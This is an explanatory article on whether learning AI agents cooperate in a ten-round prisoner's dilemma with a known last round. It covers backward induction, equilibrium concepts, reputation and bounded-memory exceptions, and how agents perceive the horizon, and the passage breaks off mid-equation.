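# Cooperation among learned AI agents in repeated games with a known last round

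## What is a game with a known last round, and how does an agent learn to play it?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, the same two players meet for several rounds, remember what happened and add up their payoffs. When both know in advance how many rounds there will be, standard game theory predicts that two players who care only about their own totals will defect in every round. A machine learning system may not learn to do this, because it learns by playing the game thousands of times and shifting towards actions that earned higher payoffs, rather than by reasoning from the rules.

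The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in early 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it 100 times in a row. They wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the outcome now called a Nash equilibrium. In his comments on their draft, John Nash already distinguished games of fixed length from games that may go on indefinitely.

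### One round and ten rounds

The game has four possible outcomes in each round. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant action. Yet if both players defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn them less than mutual cooperation, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round.

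If the players play ten rounds, each earns 30 points when both always cooperate and 10 when both always defect. Repetition also lets players answer a defection with later defections, which they could not do in a single round. Whether that threat can deter defection depends on what they know about when the game ends.

With a known horizon, both players know in advance that round ten is the last. The usual alternative is a random end, where the game continues after each round with a fixed probability p. If p is 0.9, the game also lasts ten rounds on average, but the players can't tell during any round whether it is the last. If the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round, cooperating throughout yields an average total of 3/(1 − p). Defecting from the start yields 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + p/(1 − p).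 Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever p is one half or more. In the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) caution that finite and infinite repetition are not generally equivalent, because agents who know when the game stops may act differently near the end.

Uncertainty about the game's length does not by itself remove the problem. A commonly known upper bound on the number of rounds works like a known end, an observation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Gregory Kavka. If both players know that the game cannot go past round twelve, then round twelve, if they reach it, is a known last round.

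### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy specifies an action for every history a player could face, including histories that never occur. Before round ten, the other player could have made 512 different sequences of moves. Adding up the possible sequences before each of the ten rounds gives 1,023 situations, each with two choices. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) puts the number of strategies at around 10^308.

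A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against the other player's strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium.

This definition tests strategies only along the history that actually occurs, which game theorists call the path of play. Consider a player who defects throughout but would cooperate in round ten if the other had cooperated in all nine rounds before. Against someone who always defects, that condition is never met. The other player has no reason to meet it, because cooperating nine times against a defector loses 9 points and the reward in round ten adds only 4. The pair is therefore still in a Nash equilibrium, even though cooperating in round ten would be a mistake if the condition were met, since defection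 always earns more in the last round. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring each strategy to be a best response after every possible history, including those that never occur. For a repeated game with exactly the payoffs above, *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) gives the standard result that the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is defection in every round; the proof works backwards from the last round.

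The distinction matters for learning because an agent gets experience only of histories that occur. Its behaviour after other histories may be close to arbitrary, and it will receive no payoffs that would correct it.

There are 10^308 possible strategies, so it is easier to reason about a small family of them. Lindgren and Verendel use a set of conditional cooperators, here called threshold strategies. A player using S_k cooperates for the first k rounds as long as the other player does, then defects to the end. If the other player defects earlier, the S_k player defects from the next round on. A player using S_0 therefore always defects, while a player using S_10 is willing to cooperate in every round. The sample games below show S_10 against S_9, then S_9 against S_4, with the points earned. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

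| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1: S_10 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 0 | 27 |
| Game 1: S_9 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | D 5 | 32 |
| Game 2: S_9 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 0 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | 17 |
| Game 2: S_4 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | D 5 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | 22 |

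The S_4 player beats its S_9 opponent by five points but still does badly, because S_8 would have earned 30 against the same opponent. In general, two S_k players earn 2k + 10 each. A player does best against S_k by defecting one round sooner, which earns 2k + 12. Defecting two rounds sooner earns 2k + 10 again, and three rounds sooner earns less. Lindgren and Verendel write that S_k dominates S_(k+1), but this doesn't hold against every opponent. Against S_10, for example, S_9 earns 32 and S_8 only 30. The claim becomes true once the strategies that cooperate longer than S_(k+1) have gone.

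### How an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and doesn't need to be given the payoff table. At each step it observes something, acts and receives a reward, which here is the payoff of the round. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. One complete run of ten rounds is an episode, and the sum of the ten payoffs is the return. Training usually takes a very large number of episodes, over which the policy changes gradually.

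Many researchers train the policy by gradient ascent. Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) for the expected return against the other agent's current policy. The update is

θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in θ raises the expected return fastest, and the learning rate η scales the step. Suppose a policy's only parameter is the probability of cooperating in round ten, and the opponent is certain to cooperate in that round. Raising the probability from 0 to 1 lowers the expected return by 2 points, so the gradient is −2. With a learning rate of 0.05, one update takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.8. If the opponent were certain to defect, the gradient would be −1, so the update would still lower the probability. In practice the agent cannot compute J exactly, so policy-gradient methods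 estimate the gradient from sampled episodes. They make an action more probable when the return that follows it is higher than usual, and less probable when it is lower.

Q-learning works on estimates of value instead. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, where the state is whatever the agent can observe, perhaps the round number and the previous moves. After each action it applies

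Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ sets the weight of later payoffs; at γ = 1 all ten rounds count equally. The term in brackets is the payoff just received plus the discounted payoff the agent expects to follow, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, interpret α as the rate at which new experience replaces old. Nothing follows round ten, so only the payoff counts there. If an agent with α = 0.5 and an estimate of 0 defects on a cooperator in that round and receives 5, its estimate for defecting rises to 2.5, and then to 3.75 if it does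 so again. The estimates for round nine then draw on those for round ten.

None of this happens unless the agent explores, meaning that it sometimes tries actions it does not currently favour. An agent that has cooperated in every last round has no evidence about defecting there. Under the common epsilon-greedy rule, a Q-learner picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. These random picks can disrupt cooperation. With ε at 0.1, a random pick lands on the other action half the time, so each agent departs from its preferred move in 5% of rounds. If both agents currently favour cooperation, only about 36% of ten-round episodes pass without a stray defection. Agents with a gradient-trained policy explore because they sample their actions from the policy's probabilities.

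An agent also needs another player to train against. In self-play, it trains against a copy of itself, though the term is also used more loosely for two separate agents that run the same learning algorithm against each other. The simplest arrangement is independent learning, in which each agent improves its own return and treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. An agent that learns this way is called a naive learner. Because the other agent is in fact changing too, the guarantee that Q-learning finds an optimal policy in a stable environment no longer applies. Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of an idealised pair of Q-learners in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Under some conditions, the learners' behaviour never settles, and their average payoffs stay above those of mutual defection. Learners may therefore not reach the equilibrium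 even in a game where defection is dominant.

### A pair of learners and a population

Much of the theory about repeated games comes from evolutionary models, which track how the mix of strategies in a population changes. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, through reproduction or because players copy their more successful neighbours, and occasional mutation introduces strategies that are rare or absent. No individual has to work out a better strategy. Zheng and colleagues describe imitation as looking outward, at what others earn, and reinforcement learning as looking inward, at the consequences of one's own actions.

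If everyone in a population plays S_10, S_9 has to appear in some player before it can spread. That player then earns 32 while the others earn about 30, so S_9 spreads. A learner that cooperates in the last round 95% of the time already defects there occasionally, as S_9 does. It finds that defecting there earns 2 points more and becomes more likely to do it, while the rest of its policy may hardly change. Its gain also depends on one particular opponent that is adjusting at the same time, whereas a player in a large population faces an average over many opponents. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes a simple version of this paired setup, in which two players meet in a repeated game and each may revise its own strategy after every game.

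The two pictures can also be combined. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 players who all update by gradient ascent against the whole population and never copy anyone. The population ended in constant defection when all players had the same learning rate, but when the rates varied, it ended in a strategy that reciprocates cooperation and forgives some defections. The game has no last round, so we can't assume that the cooperative result carries over to a ten-round game, but the simulations show that selfish learning can take different forms and lead to different outcomes.

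### Three outcomes

When two agents train on the ten-round game, three things could happen to cooperation, and people easily mistake one for another.

The agents may never learn to cooperate. Two untrained agents that choose at random earn 22.5 points each per episode on average. If each soon learns that defecting earns more in every round, their returns fall to about 10 without ever approaching the 30 that mutual cooperation would earn.

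Alternatively, the agents may learn to cooperate and then stop. They first learn to reciprocate, and their returns climb towards 30. Then one agent learns to defect in round ten, and the other follows. Each can now gain by defecting in round nine too, and with further training the first defection moves earlier until they defect in every round. These agents also finish at 10 points, and their final-round cooperation rate is as low as that of agents who never cooperated. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only with a record of training that tracks each round separately.

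Finally, cooperation may last until near the end. Two agents that settle on S_9 earn 28 each, and two that settle on S_8 earn 26 each. Defection in round ten is compatible with this outcome and is not in itself unraveling, which is the spread of defection to earlier rounds as training continues. Unraveling also differs from a fall in cooperation within a single game, which *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* notes as a regular finding in experiments with people. A training run that stops with both agents at 26 points is hard to classify, because they may have settled there or may still have been shifting toward earlier defection.

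## Why should a known last round end cooperation, and when does the argument fail?

The prediction that players defect from the first round comes from backward induction, which solves a game from its last round to its first, treating later rounds as already solved. In the ten-round game, no round follows round ten, so each player considers only that round's payoff, and defection is the dominant action. Both players therefore defect in round ten, whatever happened in the first nine.

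In round nine of ten, both players know they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate to earn a returned favour or avoid retaliation. Only the current round's payoff counts, and both defect. With rounds nine and ten settled, the same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, set out the argument for any finite number of rounds. They found the conclusion disturbing because people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of the game. However, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that experienced players start defecting earlier.

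Always defecting is not the best strategy against every opponent. Against S_10, it earns 14 points, while S_9 earns 32. Constant defection is a dominant strategy only when the game lasts one round, as Rasmusen points out in his textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, though some writers also call it dominant in the repeated game. Backward induction predicts constant defection because of what each player expects the other to do.

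### Every Nash equilibrium defects throughout

Backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but in every Nash equilibrium of this game, both players defect in every round that they actually play. A threat that no sensible player would carry out therefore can't sustain cooperation in equilibrium. This holds even for trained agents, which might not learn to drop such a threat because they get no practice at histories that never occur.

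To prove this, suppose that Ann and Bob are in a Nash equilibrium and that at least one of them cooperates in some round of equilibrium play. Let t be the last round in which either cooperates, and let Ann be a player who cooperates in that round. Both defect in every round after t, so Ann earns 1 point in each of the remaining 10 − t rounds.

Suppose Ann instead defects in round t and every round after it. She gains 2 points in round t if Bob cooperates and 1 point if he defects. However Bob reacts in later rounds, she still earns at least 10 − t points after round t, as much as before, because a player who defects receives 1 point if the other defects and 5 if the other cooperates. Her total rises by at least 1 point, so her original strategy was not a best response. This contradicts the assumption that the pair was in equilibrium.

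For example, two players who both use S_9 cooperate for the last time in round nine and defect in round ten. Each earns 3 + 1 = 4 points in those final two rounds, but either could earn 5 + 1 = 6 by also defecting in round nine.

The proof also works for players who randomise. In the last round in which cooperation has any chance of occurring, defecting instead gains at least 1 point multiplied by that chance. The game theorist Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the result extends to correlated equilibria, where players can base their choices on random signals from a common source.

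The argument depends on a player always being able to get at least 1 point per round by defecting. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In this dilemma it is 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection, so if a player already expects mutual defection for the rest of the game, the other player cannot threaten them with a lower payoff.

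### What the players need to know

The Nash proof holds however the players arrived at their strategies. Backward induction is often presented as reasoning that two people could do before the game starts, and this version requires them to know a lot about each other.

To defect in round ten, a player only has to prefer more points to fewer. To defect in round nine for the reasons above, the player must also expect the other to defect in round ten whatever happens. In round eight, the player must also expect the other to hold that expectation in round nine. By round one, the argument needs a chain of nine such expectations. Common knowledge of rationality supplies all of them. It means that both players are rational, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

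Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because its simultaneous moves make it a game of imperfect information, as Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. This does little to weaken the argument here, since a player who knows that defection is better against either move doesn't need to predict the other player's choice. Balkenborg and Winter showed in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) that a weaker condition than common knowledge is enough. Each player has to know that the players will be rational at later decisions, but doesn't need to know this about earlier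 ones.

A well-known objection concerns what Bob should do if Ann cooperates in round one, when the argument implies that a rational player would defect. Bob's reason for defecting in round two was that both players are rational and know it, which Ann's move seems to contradict. He could treat her move as a slip and defect as planned, or he could conclude that she reciprocates cooperation, in which case he would earn far more by cooperating too. The argument doesn't establish which conclusion he should draw, yet the case for defecting in round one depends on what he would do in round two.

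The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction after someone had departed from it. Others proved theorems that seemed to contradict Aumann's. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traced the conflict between Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to their different readings of "if the player were to reach this point". Halpern built a model in which each theorem holds under suitable assumptions.

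Aumann considers the objection unsound, but he also found a way to avoid it in the centipede game. In this game, Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. If Ann stops at once, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If she passes and Bob stops, she gets 1 and he gets 4. If Bob also passes and Ann then stops, she gets 4 and he gets 3. If she passes again and Bob stops, she gets 3 and he gets 6. Both gain if the game goes on for a while, yet each would rather stop now than have the other stop one turn later. Backward induction predicts that Ann stops immediately.

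Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, reached the same prediction by assuming common knowledge only that players choose rationally at the turns they actually reach. If the last turn that play could reach under this assumption came after the first turn, the player who moved just before it would have known that the game would end there, and would have earned a point more by stopping. Play would then never have reached that later turn, so the game must end at the first turn. Like the Nash proof, this argument depends on the last cooperative move on the path, not on how anyone would respond to a surprise. Aumann adds that the weaker assumption is enough in some games of perfect information but not all.

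The objection therefore seriously challenges backward induction as an account of how people reason, but it does not affect the Nash result. The Nash result is more relevant to a naive learner, which has no beliefs about rationality. If training converges to a pair of strategies that are exact best responses to each other in the ten-round dilemma, both players defect in every round.

### A small chance of a reciprocating partner

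Kreps and colleagues changed what the players know. In their main model, Bob thinks there is a small probability δ that Ann can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Otherwise, she is an ordinary player who wants as many points as possible. If she defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, Bob learns that she is an ordinary player, and both players defect from then on. As long as she plays as tit-for-tat would, Bob can't tell which kind of player she is.

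The end of the ten-round game shows why this can make both of them cooperate. Suppose that both have cooperated through round eight, and that Bob believes with probability q that Ann is the tit-for-tat player. Bob will defect in round ten in any case. An ordinary Ann can foresee this, so she will defect in round nine. If Bob cooperates in round nine and defects in round ten, he earns 3 + 5 against tit-for-tat and 0 + 1 against an ordinary Ann, for an expected total of 1 + 7q. If he defects in both rounds, he earns 5 + 1 against tit-for-tat and 1 + 1 against an ordinary Ann, for an expected total of 2 + 4q. So cooperating in round nine is better for him whenever q is above one third.

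This gives an ordinary Ann a reason to keep imitating tit-for-tat in round eight. If Bob cooperates in rounds eight and nine, she earns 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 points over the last three rounds by waiting until round nine to defect. Defecting in round eight would earn her only 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

In a long game a much smaller suspicion is enough. With n rounds left, Bob could cooperate until Ann first defects and then defect for good. Against tit-for-tat, this earns him 2 points per round more than mutual defection, and against an ordinary Ann he loses at most 1 point in total. His expected gain therefore grows with n. When Ann plays tit-for-tat, she repeats Bob's moves one round late, so her total is never more than 5 points below his. With these payoffs, Kreps and colleagues calculate that an ordinary Ann who keeps imitating tit-for-tat gets at least 2δ(n − 2) − 8 points more than she would from mutual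 defection. If she defects, she gains at most 4 points over mutual defection, and only once.

She therefore always imitates tit-for-tat while more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain. If δ is 0.1, the threshold is 62 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she does so for at least the first 938. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game, so those rounds make up a smaller and smaller share of the game as it gets longer.

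In a ten-round game, the same formula guarantees imitation in round one only if δ is above 0.75, which is a strong suspicion. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose. In one case with slightly different payoffs and a partner almost certain to play tit-for-tat, the bound still allows defection in the last ten rounds, although they would expect it only in the last one. The theorem is about long games and doesn't establish how much cooperation a modest δ would produce in ten rounds.

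Ann and Bob may cooperate even when Bob knows that Ann is an ordinary player, if Ann isn't sure that he knows. She imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because this earns him more too. Kreps and colleagues show that there can be any number of such layers of uncertainty about who knows what, so cooperation until near the end is rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that Ann is an ordinary player.

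The kind of doubt matters. Suppose instead that Bob suspects Ann of enjoying mutual cooperation so much that she prefers it to exploiting him. If everyone knows that Bob has ordinary payoffs, both players defect throughout, because Bob is certain to defect in the last round and even an Ann who enjoys mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate with a defector. If each suspects the other of enjoying mutual cooperation, an equilibrium with long cooperation exists, but so does one without it. Andreoni and Miller ran an experiment with human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged the reputation model a good predictor of behaviour.

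Doubt about the length of the game can also allow cooperation. Neyman showed in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. A commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds would still rule cooperation out.

### Players who settle for slightly less

The economist Roy Radner relaxed the requirement that players respond perfectly. In his approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff per round by more than a small amount ε. If both players use S_10 in the ten-round game, the best deviation is to defect in round ten, which gains 2 points, or 0.2 per round. In a 100-round game, the best deviation still gains 2 points, but only 0.02 per round. For any ε above zero, full cooperation is an approximate equilibrium once the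 game is long enough.

Benoit and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, point out that a small average loss per round can add up to a large total loss. A player who tolerates an average loss of 0.2 points per round would accept losing 20 points over 100 rounds. One can limit the total loss instead, following work by Chou and Geanakoplos, but near the end of the game that loss can be large compared with what the player can still win. For example, in the last round of the dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 of the 5 points available.

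Whether a learning agent overlooks a gain of 2 points depends on how it estimates its gradient and how long it trains. With an exact gradient, the pressure to defect on a cooperator in the last round is the same in a game of 10 rounds as in one of 100, because defecting gains 2 points in both. An agent that estimates its gradient from sampled returns may have trouble detecting a difference of 2 points in a return near 300. Training may also stop before the gain has had much effect. In either case, cooperation can last for a long time without being an equilibrium in the strict sense.

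### Players that cannot count to the end

To defect in the last round but not before, a player has to know when the last round has arrived. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) examines players with a limited ability to keep count. They are still strict maximisers and know all the rules, but they must choose strategies that can be carried out by a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the current state and the opponent's last action determine the next state.

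A machine that always defects needs one state. S_10 needs two, because it cooperates in one state until the other player defects, then moves permanently to a state in which it defects. S_9 needs ten, one for each of the first nine rounds and one for defection. If it used the same state in two of those nine rounds while the opponent kept cooperating, it would loop and never defect.

Suppose neither player can use a machine with more than nine states. If both play S_10, each earns 30 points. A player can earn more only by defecting for the first time in round ten, which takes ten states. A nine-state machine can wait until round nine to defect, but this also earns 30. Two S_10 machines are therefore in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate in all ten rounds. If either player can use one more state, this is no longer an equilibrium.

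Neyman's theorem is much more general than this example. For any whole number k, if the game has enough rounds T and both limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium whose average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 2 and 100 rounds, this range would run from 10 to 10,000 states, although 100 rounds may not be enough for the theorem to apply. Machines near the top of the range have far more states than there are rounds. The Nash proof shows that a machine that could follow the equilibrium path and also recognise the last cooperative round would gain by defecting there. Following the path must therefore use up the states that the machine would need for counting. Neyman's equilibrium does this with randomised strategies.

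In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman later showed that limiting the number of states in one of the two machines can be enough to allow cooperation. But if every player's number of states can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as in the unrestricted game, as Neyman notes in his survey.

The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor predictor of whether this exception applies to it. Even a small network doesn't have to count rounds if it receives the round number as an input, but a policy of any size can't identify the last round if it has no way to track which round it is in.

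### Games with more than one equilibrium

In the remaining cases where the argument fails, the game itself is different. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) studies repeated games in which a single round has more than one equilibrium. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have a third action, to withdraw. If both withdraw, each loses 2 points. If only one does, each loses 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of a single round, but so is mutual withdrawal, because a player who expects the other to withdraw would lose 3 points instead of 2 by doing anything else.

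The players can now cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, with the understanding that both will withdraw for the rest of the game if either defects early. Defecting in round nine gains a player 2 points but lowers its payoff in round ten from 1 to −2, a loss of 3. Neither player therefore wants to defect early, and each earns 28 points. The threat to withdraw is credible because withdrawing is a best response for a player who expects the other to withdraw. Backward induction fails at its second step because play in round ten now depends on what happened in round nine.

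Benoit and Krishna proved that in a long enough game, threats like these can support almost any average payoff that is possible in the one-round game and gives each player at least their minmax payoff. The main condition is that each player has two one-round equilibria that give them different payoffs. Smith (1995) weakened this condition in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. In a two-player game, only one player needs two different equilibrium payoffs, provided that the other can be rewarded or punished in rounds where only the first player has to act against their immediate interest.

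In their 1998 paper, Benoit and Krishna treat all these results as cases of one idea. They divide a repeated game into a long main part and a short final part, and ask whether the final part contains a large enough threat. The threat may be tiny compared with the rest of the game. Their examples include a gold watch given at retirement and guilt about betraying a partner who has always cooperated. In the ten-round dilemma, a penalty of more than 2 points for defecting would remove the temptation in round ten.

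They also show that unraveling doesn't require a last round. In their example, each player gets 0 points for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator loses 3. The game may go on forever, but the chance of another round falls over time towards one half. Late in the game, the players expect about one further round. Defecting against a cooperator then gains 3 points over cooperating and risks only about 2 points from future cooperation, so nobody cooperates at that stage, and the backward argument eliminates cooperation in the earlier rounds too. If the defector gets 4 instead of 5, the gain is 2 and the expected loss is slightly more than 2, so cooperation can survive.

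### Threats that nobody has to carry out

*Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1987) studies Nash equilibria, in which threats need not be credible. Cooperation is then possible even if the one-round game has a single equilibrium, provided that players can push each other below their equilibrium payoffs. Adding an action called punish to the dilemma lets them do this. It works like defection, except that it takes 1 extra point from the punisher and 4 from the other player.

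| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −4, 4 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **Punish** | 4, −4 | 0, −3 | −4, −4 |

Defecting is still better than either alternative, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and backward induction still leads to defection in all ten rounds. But defecting no longer guarantees Ann 1 point per round, because the best she can get if Bob punishes her is −3.

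Suppose that Ann and Bob both cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and that each would punish an early defection in every remaining round. If Ann defects in round nine, she earns 5 and then −3, a total of 2. If she waits until round ten, she earns 3 and then 1, a total of 4. Neither player gains by defecting early, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and each earns 28 points. Bob never has to punish Ann in this equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because if she did defect in round nine, he would lose a point by punishing her in round ten and gain nothing.

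A reasoning opponent might not believe Bob's threat, but a naive learner learns only from its experience, which may include very few early defections. If Ann's policy defects in round nine in only 1% of episodes, Bob's habit of punishing loses him an average of 0.01 points per episode, so training does little to remove it. As Ann learns that defecting early loses her points, she does it less often, and Bob's training has even less effect on the habit. His threat can therefore survive training even though he would do better not to carry it out.

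Cooperation in round nine may not survive if the agents keep exploring at a fixed rate. Ann's random defections teach her that Bob punishes defection, but they also keep giving Bob experience of punishing in the last round, and he gradually learns to defect there instead. Ann loses 4 points when Bob punishes her, so once he does so less than half the time, her expected loss is smaller than the 2 points she gains immediately by defecting in round nine.

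This possibility matters for pricing agents, which may be able to push a rival's profit below its one-round equilibrium level by cutting prices. It doesn't apply to the original ten-round dilemma, where no threat, credible or not, can hold a defector below 1 point per round. If two trained agents that know the round number still cooperate under exactly these payoffs, at least one of them could earn more by defecting sooner but has not yet learned to.

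## When does a trained agent know which round is the last?

The proof that cooperation can't be an equilibrium assumes that a player can defect in the last cooperative round without changing its earlier play. A trained agent can't necessarily do this just because every training episode ends after ten rounds. The training program counts the rounds, but the agent's policy depends only on what the agent observes. If round ten looks the same to the agent as round five, its policy must cooperate with the same probability in both.

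*AI4GCC* (2023), a discussion of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, warns that a fixed episode length makes defection at every step the only equilibrium, and suggests drawing the length at random. The warning is correct for agents that can recognise the last step, but agents that can't are playing a different game, even with the same payoffs and number of rounds.

### How the horizon reaches a policy

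The most direct way for an agent to know which round is the last is to receive the round number as an input. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents the remaining time as a single number scaled between −1 and 1. They note that the elapsed time works equally well if the limit never changes. An agent that trains on thousands of ten-round episodes can learn that round ten is the last, because no round ever follows it. If the length varies between episodes, the agent needs the number of rounds left.

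Other observations can also reveal the round. A seller who starts with ten units and sells one each round can work it out from the remaining stock. A running score also works, because two players who have always cooperated have exactly 27 points each before round ten. If a researcher removes the round number but leaves the score, agents can therefore still infer the round. Pardo and colleagues give the distance a simulated robot has travelled as another example, and suggest that such clues help explain why agents without a time input often perform fairly well.

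An agent with enough memory can work out the round number without being given it. An agent that sees only the previous round's moves can recognise round one, because no moves came before it, but if both players keep cooperating, rounds two to ten look identical. A recurrent network carries information from one round to the next, and a transformer can read the whole history at once, so either can count to ten. Memory also limited Neyman's automata, since S_9 needed ten states to count.

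In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents learn to keep time when a task rewards it. An agent saw two flashes between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds apart, then had to wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target. Agents with a recurrent memory became almost perfectly accurate, including on intervals they had not trained on. Activity in their memory units rose during the first interval and fell back during the second. Agents learned the task just as well when the weights of the recurrent memory stayed at their random starting values.

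Agents without any memory also learned the task, though less accurately. They moved their gaze along a fixed path during the wait, so the gaze's position on the screen showed how much time had passed. An agent with no memory and no access to the round number may therefore still be able to tell which round is the last, if it can leave traces of its own behaviour in the environment.

The number of rounds is a poor guide to whether agents can recognise the last one. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, use a six-round dilemma in which the policy sees only the most recent moves, so the last round is hard to recognise. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use 100 rounds as a substitute for an infinite game. They judge that their small networks will learn to behave as if a game this long had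 no end, even though the agents are recurrent and read the full history, which gives them enough information to count the rounds.

Language models usually get the horizon from a sentence in the prompt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares games of a fixed length that both players know at the start with games of arbitrary length. *FAIRGAME* (2025) varies whether the models know the number of rounds. A model that isn't told the number has to guess how likely another round is, so withholding the number differs from specifying a random end. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by comparing a stated fixed horizon with a stated probability of continuing that gives the same expected number of rounds.

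A model may also misread what it is told about a game's length. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which Google's Gemini was playing a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini wrote that the expected length was four rounds and used this to justify cooperating. The correct figure was 1/0.75, or about 1.33 rounds. Four would have been correct for a 25% chance of ending.

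### Training on a time limit that the agent cannot see

When an agent can't observe the time limit, situations that differ only in the time remaining look identical to it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this state aliasing. Pardo and colleagues illustrate it with the Last Moment problem, in which an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump and earn 1 point. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 point at every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, jumping at the last step earns 1 point, while jumping at the first earns 1 and then loses 9. An agent that sees the time can learn to wait until the last step to jump, but one that doesn't can do no better than stay put.

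Defecting against a tit-for-tat player similarly brings an immediate gain, followed by a loss unless the game has ended. The same researchers found this kind of behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. With the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, in a way that would have made it fall over if the simulation had continued.

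A hidden limit also distorts what the agent learns about its situation. Suppose a Q-learner sees only the previous round's moves, gives all payoffs equal weight and plays against tit-for-tat. If it always cooperates, it sees "both cooperated" nine times per episode, before rounds two to ten, and the episode ends after one of those nine rounds. The update therefore adds a future value in eight cases out of nine. Writing Q for the estimated value of cooperating in this situation,

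Q = 3 + (8/9) Q

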